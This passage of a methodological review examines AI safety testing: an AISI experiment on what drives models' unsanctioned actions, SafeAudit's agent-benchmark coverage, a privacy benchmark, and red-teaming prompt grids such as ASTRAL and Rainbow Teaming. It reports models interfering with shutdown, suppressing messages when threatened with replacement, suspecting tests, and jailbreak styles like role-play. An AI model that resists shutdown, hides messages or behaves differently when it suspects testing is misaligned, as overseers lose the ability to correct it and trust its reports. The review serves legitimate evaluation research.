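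Random draws leave these gaps, but unlike a covering array, they can be used to estimate failure rates. GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in 793 runs of one corporate email environment, so by the rule of three its failure rate there is below about 0.4%. This bound holds only for the mixture of settings that the team chose, which doesn't resemble any real company's email: the AI faces a threat of replacement in half the runs and a conflict over goals in three-quarters. The results could be reweighted to reflect real use, but nobody knows how often each setting occurs in practice.

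The draws also covered only the listed factors. The eleven environments are variations on six basic scenarios, which the team wrote rather than sampled. They found it hard to invent scenarios in which all twelve factors could vary sensibly, and they consider the small number of distinct environments a major limit on their evidence. The experiment explores millions of variations on these six scenarios, but extending its results to other scenarios requires a separate argument.

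### Why the team measured changes

Across all the runs, the models behaved in unsanctioned ways 21% of the time. This average is a poor guide to the models' behaviour because the rate varied from 5% in some environments to 51% in another, and from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team also ran some models more often in the environments where it expected to learn most, so dividing the runs differently would have changed the average.

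Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in a test designed to provoke this. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be easy to push into almost any behaviour with a carefully written scenario. The rate of interference is consistent with both explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore studied how the rate changes when one factor changes. If the model interferes just as often when the shutdown threatens some other program, self-preservation becomes a less likely explanation.

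The institute measured each change as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio is the number by which a change multiplies those odds. The same rise of four percentage points multiplies the odds by about 5.2 when it goes from 1% to 5%, but by about 1.17 when it goes from 50% to 54%. When a behaviour is rare, an odds ratio of 2 means it happens about twice as often.

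To estimate the ratios, the team fitted a logistic model, in which the probability of unsanctioned behaviour is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

The number *b* sets the starting level for a given model and environment. Each *c* depends only on the setting of one factor. Adding the *c*s multiplies the odds. Suppose an assistant suppresses a message in 10% of runs, and a goal instruction and a goal conflict each multiply the odds by 1.5. The rate is then about 14% with either one alone and 20% with both.

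The formula greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. It uses 54 numbers, one for each of the 53 settings and one for the starting level, to predict a rate for each of the 7,372,800 combinations, the vast majority of which nobody ran.

### What separate effects leave out

Those predictions come from a formula in which a factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other settings are, so they can miss an effect completely. Suppose the email assistant suppresses 10% of replacement notices when the user is at work and 20% when the user is away, but does the reverse with complaints. If all four situations are equally common, the formula predicts 15% for each, and a tester would wrongly conclude that neither the content of the message nor the user's absence makes any difference.

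The formula works better for a failure that needs two conditions together, but it can give the wrong cause. Suppose the assistant suppresses half of all replacement notices sent to absent users and 1% of everything else. If the formula is fitted to equal numbers of the four situations, it predicts that the assistant suppresses about 49% of replacement notices sent to absent users, close to the true 50%. But it also implies that each condition alone multiplies the odds of suppression nearly fifty times, when neither has any effect alone.

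A model can include extra terms for such interactions. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) presents a logistic model with four attack factors and a term for how each one's effect changes with the instructions the system receives. In the twelve-factor experiment, a term for every pair of settings would add 1,251 numbers to the original 54. Järviniemi and colleagues checked only a few interactions, such as whether action efficacy matters more when the AI has a goal, and found no significant effects. They expected most interactions to be smaller than the separate effects and harder to estimate. That may be true on average, but safety testers also care about rare exceptions, like the picture questions that Wan and Wang's models failed only under combined changes.

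To check how much the formula misses, the team ran a random selection of combinations 30 times each for a few models and environments. This let them separate chance variation from variation that the settings might explain. Even with extra factors specific to each environment, the formula captured only about half of the explainable variation on average. With only the standard twelve factors, it often captured much less. In an environment where the AI reviews transcripts for cheating, one model's results seemed to depend heavily on which transcripts it received, a factor that neither version of the formula included.

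### What changed the models' behaviour

To compare the two types of factor, the team fitted the formula with all twelve factors, with only the strategic ones, with only the non-strategic ones, and with none, and measured how well each version predicted the results. The strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the overall improvement in prediction. For most of the 17 models with enough data, their share was between 30% and 70%.

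UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. For instance, the reasoning tag had eight settings but hardly any effect. Replacing it with an influential instruction would have reduced the strategic share without any change in the models.

Goal instructions and goal conflict had the largest individual effects among the strategic factors, each changing the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. Among the other factors, instructions to avoid misaligned actions and instructions about whether to act independently had the largest effects. This result is useful because developers can easily change such instructions.

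The team also fitted the formula separately to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment. Where goal instructions or goal conflict had a statistically significant effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour, as expected, in 92% of cases. This agreement across models and environments makes it unlikely that the effect comes from one oddly worded scenario. But the 92% excludes every case without a statistically significant effect, including those in which a model never misbehaved.

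The effects of threats and reasoning privacy were less consistent, and those of oversight and efficacy were even less so. The weak effect of efficacy is some evidence that the models weren't carefully calculating what their actions would achieve. It may also reflect how the team wrote the settings. The scenarios often discussed goal conflicts over several paragraphs, whereas a single calendar entry might be the only sign that suppressing an email would be pointless. A model can't respond to a setting it doesn't notice, and a table of factors doesn't show how noticeable each setting is.

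Irrelevant filler affected the companies' models differently. With more filler, Anthropic's models behaved in unsanctioned ways more often and Meta's did so less often. Google's models hardly changed, and results for OpenAI's were mixed. Anthropic's models would therefore look safer relative to Meta's in short, tidy scenarios than in a cluttered inbox. Testers might easily leave filler out of a scenario structure because it has nothing to do with the opportunity to misbehave.

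More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but even with hundreds of thousands of runs, much of this effect came from the chip-purchasing environment. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email there unless the scenario contained a conflict. The team read the transcripts and found that the models often asked the employee to confirm the request first, as a careful human assistant might. The grader counted this as unsanctioned because the email didn't go out. When the team removed this environment and three others with ambiguous behaviour, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly among the more capable half of the models.

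Some models also suspected that they were being tested. GPT-5 reviewed 6,794 of Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts and judged that the model had at least considered this possibility in 30% of them. The figure was 69% in one corporate email environment and 3% in one version of the Slack environment. Goal conflicts and threats made such suspicions more likely, so these factors may change behaviour partly by making the test more obvious. The team couldn't separate this effect from the factors' direct effect on behaviour with their data. In one transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the test and refused to take part, which counted as unsanctioned because it never passed on a security alert.

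### Tuning an environment until something goes wrong

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour. The team couldn't have measured what makes the behaviour more common without any cases of it, so they revised the environments until it appeared. Some needed a couple of changes, while others needed around a dozen attempts or substantial rewriting.

This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to study and to test a claim about it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) warned brain researchers about this "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example in which researchers divide brain cells into quiet and busy groups based on their measured activity, then measure them again after an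 intervention. The quiet cells become busier and the busy ones quieter even if the intervention does nothing, because some of the cells were only quiet or busy by chance the first time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The same thing can happen in a safety test. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the email assistant faces replacement. The threat has no effect, and the assistant suppresses the message 2% of the time in every version, with or without it. The tester runs each version 50 times and keeps the one with the most failures, which will usually have about three, or 6%. When the tester removes the threat and runs that version another 50 times, the assistant fails about once, so the threat seems to have tripled the rate.

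Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend choosing with one set of data and testing with another. Running the chosen version again with the threat in place would reveal the mistake in this example. But fresh runs may not help if the versions really differ. A tester who rewrites a scenario until it works with a threat may produce wording that depends on the threat. Removing the threat then spoils the scenario, and the rate falls for reasons unrelated to self-preservation.

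Järviniemi and colleagues took two precautions against this. They tried each change on randomly drawn combinations of settings, and aimed to raise the average rate across them instead of the rate in the most provocative combination. They also picked the models for these trials at random, to avoid tuning the environments to one model's weaknesses. Some bias may remain, because they drew the settings they thought provocative more often and so tuned the environments mostly on those. They acknowledge this but don't consider it a major problem. The precautions seem sensible, but the team had no untuned environments for comparison, so it couldn't measure how well the precautions worked.

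Such precautions can make a comparison between settings fairer, but the environments still aren't typical of real use, because the team kept rewriting them until models misbehaved. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results apply to "more natural and less adversarially constructed settings". The effect of a goal conflict might apply to ordinary office work even though the 21% rate doesn't, but the experiment can't establish that.

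Selecting finished scenarios by their results causes a similar problem. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) kept only scenarios in which at least one model had misbehaved, so its reported rates are not base rates.

In *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a member of the AISI team proposes judging this kind of research by how well it predicts what models do in environments that researchers have held back. Researchers could test whether the effects in the twelve-factor experiment generalise by fitting the formula to five of the six basic scenarios and predicting the factors' effects in the sixth.

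Researchers can also start from a real incident instead of designing a scenario. In a later AISI investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the record of one such incident and varied the information in it, using random combinations of compatible changes.

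## SafeAudit: listing tool-use sequences to find what benchmarks miss

SafeAudit, which a Purdue University team published in March 2026, looks for unsafe situations that existing benchmarks for AI agents leave out. It starts from those benchmarks, whereas the twelve-factor experiment started from six scenarios and turned them into millions of variations. The SafeAudit paper, *Who Tests the Testers?*, argues that people and models who write tests tend to think of obvious failures, so nobody knows how well a passing score shows that an agent is safe. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that much agent-safety testing concentrates on attacks and neglects failures in routine work.

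### From a sequence of tools to a test

A language model generates SafeAudit's tests in two phases. In the first phase, it reads descriptions of the agent's tools, lists sequences of calls that a real request could trigger, and works out where each sequence could go wrong. Suppose the email assistant can also pay bills, and a user writes "Pay the June invoice from Harris". The assistant has to find the invoice, look up the payee, send the money and check that it arrived. It could fail at several points:

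- **Lookup:** two payees are called Harris, and the assistant takes the first without asking.
- **Execution:** it picks the right Harris but uses an account number that is out of date.
- **Verification:** the bank rejects the payment, and the assistant reports success without checking.

In the second phase, the model turns each pattern into specific requests. It varies the user's role, so one may be a start-up's finance chief running payroll and another a charity treasurer paying out grants. It also varies how much the user delegates, from a hurried request to an explicit instruction not to check back. The Purdue team gave the model a few examples to imitate. In one, a user asks an agent to forward confidential accounts to the "billing head". The agent's search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and it picks the wrong one.

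For the main experiment, the model wrote 25 patterns per environment and 20 requests per pattern, which makes 500 cases per environment. This is enumeration only in a loose sense, because the model proposes just the patterns that seem likely to cause trouble. Some environments have 40 tools, which allow about 105 million sequences of three to five calls. Most of those sequences are useless, but nobody has listed the useful ones, so we don't know what share of them the 500 cases cover.

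### Turning a benchmark into rules

Without such a total, the team needed another way to decide whether a benchmark already covers a new case. Similar wording is a poor guide, because two requests can look alike and fail for different reasons. The team therefore treats two failures as different if they need different safety rules. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each benchmark case, a language model writes a rule that would prevent the failure, such as "MUST ask the user to choose when a search returns several contacts".
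2. A program selects the rule that makes the agent safe on the most cases, then the one that fixes the most remaining cases, and so on. A person removes duplicates. This left between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
3. The team adds the rules to the agent's instructions in turn and runs the new cases. When a judge model rates a case safe, the team removes it.
4. The cases that are still unsafe after the last rule count as uncovered. The uncovered rate is their share of all the generated cases.

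The rule about contacts might also make the assistant ask which Harris the user means. If so, the benchmark covers that failure. The wrong account number will probably remain uncovered if no benchmark case involves outdated details. This measure needs only the agent's actions, unlike the internal coverage scores for neural networks.

### Uncovered rates in twelve environments

The team audited four environments from each of three benchmarks. *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024) covers everyday tasks, AgentHarm consists of harmful requests, and ToolSafety tests the misuse of external services. The team compared SafeAudit with two other ways of generating 500 cases. One asks a model for ways the agent could fail. The other adapts a method from *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) and starts from categories of risk.

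The table gives the uncovered rate as a percentage. The first three results columns are for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The last two show SafeAudit's results for agents running on other small models from 2024.

| Benchmark and environment | Direct prompting | SIRAJ | SafeAudit | SafeAudit, Claude 3.5 Haiku | SafeAudit, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: email | 31.8 | 40.0 | 56.4 | 52.2 | 27.8 |
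| Agent-SafetyBench: health | 20.2 | 21.8 | 69.6 | 62.0 | 18.2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench: travel | 28.6 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 21.4 |
| Agent-SafetyBench: social media | 22.6 | 24.2 | 63.4 | 58.8 | 11.0 |
| AgentHarm: drugs | 4.2 | 4.8 | 18.6 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| AgentHarm: financial | 7.6 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 16.8 |
| AgentHarm: harassment | 10.8 | 9.5 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| AgentHarm: social media | 9.2 | 21.4 | 18.0 | 6.4 | 19.6 |
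| ToolSafety: e-commerce | 33.0 | 57.6 | 58.2 | 24.6 | 29.8 |
| ToolSafety: web search | 31.2 | 21.4 | 41.6 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| ToolSafety: utilities | 22.4 | 58.2 | 78.0 | 30.2 | 34.6 |
| ToolSafety: video | 51.6 | 42.9 | 62.2 | 28.8 | 14.4 |

SafeAudit had the highest uncovered rate of the three methods in 31 of the 36 combinations of environment and agent. The team's main claim is that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. SafeAudit's 36 results average 31%, but 17 are below 20%, including every result for AgentHarm.

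SafeAudit used GPT-5-mini to check whether the uncovered cases were new kinds of failure. The model classified each case by how the error arose (such as ambiguity or outdated information), at which stage, and what distinguished the right action from the wrong one. A case counted as new if no benchmark case had the same combination. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases were new. SafeAudit also reports about 11% new patterns, which may be a share of all generated cases, since half of 20% is 10%. In one new case, the agent replied to the correct invoice but took the payment link from a different, forwarded message.

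### What the uncovered rate depends on

Each uncovered case gives a developer something specific to fix. The percentage is harder to interpret, because it depends on much more than the benchmark.

The rate depends heavily on the agent. In Agent-SafetyBench's email environment, it is 56.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% with GPT-5. Across five environments, it ranges from 6.6% to 13.4% with GPT-5 and from 27.8% to 46.4% with Qwen3-32B, an open model. The Purdue team attributes GPT-5's low rates to its safety training and its ability to apply rules to new situations, neither of which makes the benchmark more complete.

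An agent can also get a low rate because it fails at tasks in general. Without any added rules, the Llama agent completed only 56–72% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84–92% for GPT-4o-mini, so it may often have failed before it could do harm. And because the rate is a share of all generated cases, a case counts as covered even if the agent would have handled it safely without the rules. AgentHarm's low rates could mean that its cases yield good rules, or that agents refuse such requests anyway.

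SafeAudit's prompt instructs the generator to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block. This pushes up the uncovered rate and is close to an instruction to maximise it. The published prompt for the direct-prompting baseline contains no such instruction, so SafeAudit's lead over that baseline doesn't come only from working through tool sequences.

The rules may also represent the benchmark poorly. The team found that general rules such as "MUST verify all data" didn't work, so it asked for rules specific enough to stop each failure. Narrow rules leave more cases uncovered, which the team could measure by deriving rules from half of a benchmark and testing them on the other half. For ToolSafety, it derived the rules from 50 cases per environment, although the full dataset has 15,569 conversations. Some of SafeAudit's "uncovered" failures may therefore appear in conversations the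 team didn't use.

The rate also falls because a single safe verdict removes a case permanently, and both agents and judges vary from run to run. Suppose an agent fails on a case 90% of the time and the rules have no effect. The case then has a 48% chance of staying unsafe through seven runs and a 12% chance through twenty. A benchmark with more rules could look more complete for this reason alone.

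The team's text and pseudocode also differ on whether the rules accumulate in the agent's instructions or appear one at a time. A failure that needs two rules together can occur only if they accumulate. When the team shuffled the rules, the rate had a standard deviation of 5 to 9 percentage points, which the team considers low. If the rules appear one at a time, their order can't affect the rate, so that variation must come from chance.

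The judge was a small model from *Agent-SafetyBench*, trained on 4,000 labelled examples. It was right on 91.5% of 200 test interactions, compared with 75.5% for GPT-4o, but all 200 came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the Purdue team repeated part of its experiment with GPT-4.1 as the judge, SafeAudit still beat direct prompting in all four environments checked, but its lead fell by at least half in two of them. In the email environment, it fell from 25 points to 12.

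Adding a second judge doesn't settle what the agent should have done, because judges may agree about what it did but disagree about whether it was unsafe. If a user has told the assistant not to check back, for example, it may be reasonable to pay the Harris the user more likely meant. SafeAudit deliberately generates requests like this, and some of its prompts ask for wording that implies someone has already checked the details.

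The team found that changing the number of patterns from 25 to between 20 and 35 made little difference. With the rules added, the agents completed only one or two fewer of every 25 ordinary tasks, so the rules didn't make them refuse everything. The team doesn't claim to measure absolute completeness, because the space of unsafe interactions has no limit. But even as a relative measure, the uncovered rate doesn't measure how often users make the generated requests.

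### When a curve flattens

The team also measured how the uncovered rate changes with the number of tests. In two environments, it generated 1,000 cases and calculated the rate for the first 10, the first 20 and so on up to 100. The rate rose and then levelled off, which the team interprets as progress towards broader coverage.

That interpretation is doubtful, because a proportion has no general tendency to rise as a random sample grows. If half of all cases are uncovered, samples of 10 and 100 will both average 50% uncovered, though the smaller samples will vary more, with a standard deviation of 16 points compared with 5. A steady rise suggests that the later cases happened to be harder, or that the first few were unrepresentative.

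A discovery curve counts the distinct kinds of failure found so far. It can only rise, and it flattens as new kinds become rarer. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, shows how to use such a curve in software testing by borrowing methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If *n* tests have revealed *S* kinds of behaviour, of which *f*₁ appeared exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, then

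chance that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

total number of kinds ≈ *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

The first formula is the Good–Turing estimate. Böhme applied both formulas to a fuzzer, a program that tests software by making random changes to sample inputs. The fuzzer was testing an image-reading library, and he counted the distinct paths its inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The estimated chance of a new path was therefore about 1 in 142,000 per input, and the estimated total was about 6,370 paths. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was about 18% higher than the later one.

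The estimated total covers only what the same fuzzer could find with unlimited time. The same limit would apply to SafeAudit if the team counted distinct failures. Once the curve flattened, the team would know that its generator had few new failures left to find, but a different generator or an ordinary user might still produce one that this generator never would.

The calculation is more informative about behaviour after release if the tests come from real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a failure of a kind not seen before. A developer can recalculate the bound after every session and stop testing when it is low enough, without weakening the guarantee. The developer can also define a failure as new if existing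 fixes wouldn't prevent it, which is close to SafeAudit's definition.

Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had grouped into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 randomly drawn sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The method can correct for test tasks that differ from real ones, but only if the tester knows how much more or less common each task is in the tests than in real use, which nobody knows for SafeAudit's cases. The bound also counts all failures equally, so the unseen ones could be rare and disastrous.

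### Correct answers from a written policy

A tester who builds scenarios from explicit factors can sometimes work out the right action in advance, which leaves much less for the judge to decide. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did this in *PiSAs* (2026) for agents that serve a team and may pass private information to the wrong person or use it for the wrong purpose. Their benchmark has 265 scenarios based on nine kinds of workplace decision, such as whether to discharge a patient or clear a drone for flight. For most of these, they list the facts that matter, give each fact a few possible values, and write a policy that assigns an outcome to every combination. A program then generates all the combinations, removes the impossible ones and applies the policy.

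In a simplified version of the hospital task, a patient is stable or unstable, walks alone or needs help, and has support at home or doesn't. That gives eight combinations. The policy keeps every unstable patient in hospital, which decides four of them. If a stable patient needs help walking but has support at home, the policy sends them to home health services.

The program also finds the smallest set of facts that determines each outcome. If the patient is unstable, that fact alone is enough. For the patient going home with services, the agent needs all three facts. Any other information the agent gathers or passes on for the decision counts as inappropriate. The test therefore includes the correct decision and the facts needed to make it.

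To keep the answer unambiguous, the program discards any combination with more than one smallest set. Suppose a policy grounds a drone if the pilot's training has lapsed or if permission to use the airspace is missing. When both problems occur, either is enough to ground the drone, so the program drops the case. This rule can exclude situations in which two things go wrong at once, which covering arrays aim to include.

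Every fact has a label, so Gupta and colleagues can show which kinds of information leak. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, access to everything and told it to prioritise privacy. In at least one of three runs, it included 43% of the facts that looked relevant but weren't, and 36% of the private details attached to useful facts, such as the medical reason for an absence. It included only 0.2% of unrelated personal details. When each user had a separate agent, 80% to 100% of runs leaked something or missed a necessary fact, depending on the model and how the agents communicated.

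Language models still check the results, but they mostly only have to decide whether a particular fact appears in a piece of text. The pair of judges agreed with the majority of human annotators 88.7% of the time.

The labels can be wrong too. Human reviewers agreed with 86.5% of the labels for whether a fact was appropriate to use. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, they would have allowed information that the benchmark forbids. An error in a policy can also affect every scenario built from it. Gupta and colleagues used language models to help find such errors. When they tested this by planting 105 mistakes in one task, the models caught 83% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. The scenarios are invented, and the agents receive facts as prepared items instead of having to pick them out of real emails or meetings. The leak rates therefore don't show how often agents would leak information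 at work.

The same approach could settle the argument about Harris. A policy might allow payment only if one payee matches and the account number is current, even when the user has said not to check back. These three factors have two settings each, which gives eight combinations, and the assistant may pay in two of them. People could still object to the policy, but they would have to argue about it only once, before testing. A policy for payments is fairly easy to write, but one covering every complaint that might reach the assistant's inbox would be much harder.

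## Generated red-team prompts: grids of risk and style, and conflicts between values

SafeAudit lets a language model decide which failures to look for. In red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, testers often decide this themselves. They fix a grid of two or three factors, such as the subject and style of a harmful request, and a language model then writes prompts for each combination, or cell.

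### ASTRAL's 420 cells

Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, built a grid from three factors:

- 14 safety categories, including self-harm, financial crime, privacy and terrorism
- six writing styles: slang, dialect, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions
- five persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert or quoting statistics

This gives 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 cells. With three prompts per cell, a full suite has 1,260 prompts. The team wanted a balanced and current suite because existing collections are uneven and go out of date. In one collection, only 1 of 839 drug-related entries mentioned fentanyl.

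GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts. For each safety category, it had access to 20 earlier prompts that had drawn unsafe replies. In the fullest version of the tool, it was also given examples of each style and technique and could search the web for recent news. GPT-3.5 also graded the replies. On a trial set of 706 replies, half of them unsafe, it caught 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. All 706 came from GPT-3.5, so the trial doesn't show how well it grades other models' replies.

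The table compares the fullest version of ASTRAL with 1,260 prompts drawn from an existing collection. Role-play accounts for a sixth of ASTRAL's prompts.

| Model | Unsafe replies, existing prompts | Unsafe replies, ASTRAL | ASTRAL's unsafe replies from role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 107 | 265 | 116 |
| GPT-4 | 26 | 59 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 76 | 22 |
| Mistral | 128 | 340 | 114 |
| Vicuna | 240 | 315 | 81 |
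| Llama 2 | 8 | 54 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 59 | 71 | 11 |

ASTRAL drew 1,180 unsafe replies, almost twice as many as the existing prompts (602). Both suites had 90 prompts per safety category, so category balance can't explain the difference. Every version of ASTRAL used the same grid and started from prompts that had already worked, so the experiment doesn't show how much the grid helped.

The grid is more clearly useful for comparing settings, because every style appears equally often with every category. Role-play produced 44% of GPT-3.5's unsafe replies but only 7% of Llama 2's. The persuasion techniques differed much less.

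### The same cells, two months later

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, used ASTRAL to run 10,080 prompts on a pre-release test version of the model. GPT-3.5 marked 122 replies as unsafe and another 29 as uncertain. The team read all 151 and confirmed that 87 were unsafe. When unsafe replies are this rare, a few false alarms per thousand replies make up a large part of what a grader flags. The team didn't check the replies that GPT-3.5 marked as safe, so the 87 excludes any failures it missed.

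Another 4,491 prompts (45%) triggered a policy error, apparently from a filter that blocked them before they reached the model. The team counted these as safe. The service as a whole therefore failed on 0.9% of the prompts (87), while the model failed on 1.6% of those that reached it. The difference matters if the company later changes the filter.

Some verdicts depended on the graders' own views. In one reply, o3-mini gave arguments for civilian gun ownership, and the team, which works in Spain, noted that people elsewhere might find this more acceptable.

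The team used one suite from November 2024 and another from January 2025. On political topics, the fullest version of ASTRAL produced two confirmed failures from 90 prompts in the first suite and 29 from 450 in the second. Many of the political prompts in the second suite concerned Donald Trump's pardons of the January 6 rioters, then in the news. The difference could partly be chance, but it illustrates a weakness of grids, since the November suite covered all 420 cells, as the January one did, and still left out questions people would be asking two months later.

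### Keeping the strongest prompt in each cell

ASTRAL writes its prompts without using the results of earlier ones. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) had already described a grid whose prompts improve as testing goes on. The grid had ten kinds of risk and ten styles of attack, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. At each step, a model takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it to fit another. The system under test answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares the answer with the reply to that cell's current prompt. Whichever prompt drew the less safe reply stays in the cell.

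After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two small Llama models, and 98% worked against Mistral and Vicuna. These figures are much higher than ASTRAL's because they count only the best of about 20 attempts per cell. Nearly every combination of risk and style therefore contains a prompt that works, but the figures don't measure how often an ordinary prompt in that cell would work.

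*STELLAR*, mentioned earlier, compares its evolutionary search with ASTRAL on six models. ASTRAL found more failures than random or 4-way combinations of features on only two of them. The evolutionary search, which recombines the features of prompts that did well, had on average 2.2 times the failure rate of the best alternative. But random combinations often found a wider variety of failures. When the team sorted all the failures into groups of similar ones, random combinations reached 89–96% of the groups, the evolutionary search 79–98% and ASTRAL 56–93%. The random method also had more features to combine than ASTRAL, including politeness and typing errors, which may explain its advantage over ASTRAL.

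### Testing rules one at a time

These grids start from a list of harms. Testers can also start from a model specification, a document that a company uses in training to, among other things, set out how its models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes prompts that target more than 100 individual statements from such documents. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, and tests models against them in multi-turn conversations.

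OpenAI also has a test of this kind, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), with 596 mostly everyday prompts for 225 clauses of the company's specification. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they aren't weighted by importance or real use.

Such a suite has fewer than three prompts per clause, so it can cover every clause but not how the clauses interact. The 225 clauses form 25,200 pairs, and a model that follows two rules when each applies alone may have no way to follow both at once.

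### Values from real conversations, paired at random

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts. The team included researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They built scenarios from pairs of values, such as social equity and business effectiveness.

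The values came from *Values in the Wild*, for which Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 of users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude then labelled the values that seemed to guide each reply, which produced a list of 3,307 values. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

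A list of 3,307 values has 3,307 × 3,306 / 2 = 5,466,471 possible pairs. Zhang and colleagues randomly sampled 150,000 of them (2.7%). Each value appears in about 90 of the sampled pairs, so the sample covers single values thoroughly but leaves out most of the possible conflicts.

For each pair of values, a model wrote a question that an assistant couldn't answer without favouring one over the other. In one example, an internet company asks whether it should charge less in poor rural areas than in rich cities. The model then wrote two more versions, one pushing hard towards each value. The user might insist that charging everyone the same is cruel, or that discounts would ruin the company. These versions are harder to answer because a balanced response is likely to disappoint the user.

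Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the questions, because the team had found that each model tends towards particular topics and a particular style. Three versions of 150,000 questions would have made 450,000, but the team removed refusals and incomplete attempts, which left about 410,000. The models often refused to write about dangerous biology and chemistry, so the final set contains too few real risks of those kinds.

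### Measuring disagreement

Twelve models answered the questions: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each question, Claude 4 Opus wrote a seven-point scale for each of the two values, describing answers that ranged from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A grader model then matched every answer to the closest description on each scale. The team used this method because models give unreliable scores when asked directly for a number.

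The disagreement on a question is the larger of two standard deviations:

*D* = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

Suppose five models score 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 on social equity, and 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 on business effectiveness. The standard deviations are about 1.8 and 0.5, so *D* is 1.8. The team counted a *D* of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two models to differ by three points or more. Of about 300,000 sufficiently distinct questions, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

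This measure doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. It resembles query by committee, a machine-learning method from 1992 in which several models predict labels for unlabelled examples and people label the ones on which the models disagree. Here, disagreement helps people find questions where the specification may be unclear, since models trained on the same clear rules should mostly give similar answers.

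### When all five OpenAI models fail

To check whether disagreement reveals problems in a specification, the team gave three models the full text of OpenAI's specification and asked them to judge the answers of five OpenAI models. An answer failed if at least two of the three judges found it non-compliant or couldn't decide. Each column of the table is based on 1,000 scenarios.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
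|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

Zhang and colleagues see the bottom row as a sign of faults in the specification. If five models give very different answers and none is acceptable, perhaps no acceptable answer exists. Their reading of individual cases supports this. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users mean well but also avoid giving dangerous information, so either answering or refusing a researcher's risky question can break a rule.

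The percentages alone are weaker evidence. Among scenarios where at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6% of the random ones (1.1 out of 23.9) and 6.2% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed (5.1 out of 82.1). Shared failures therefore increased mostly because failures of any kind became more common. One could expect the proportion of shared failures to shrink as answers grow more varied, so the steady share gives the team's explanation some support. But harder questions could produce the same pattern even if the specification were perfectly consistent.

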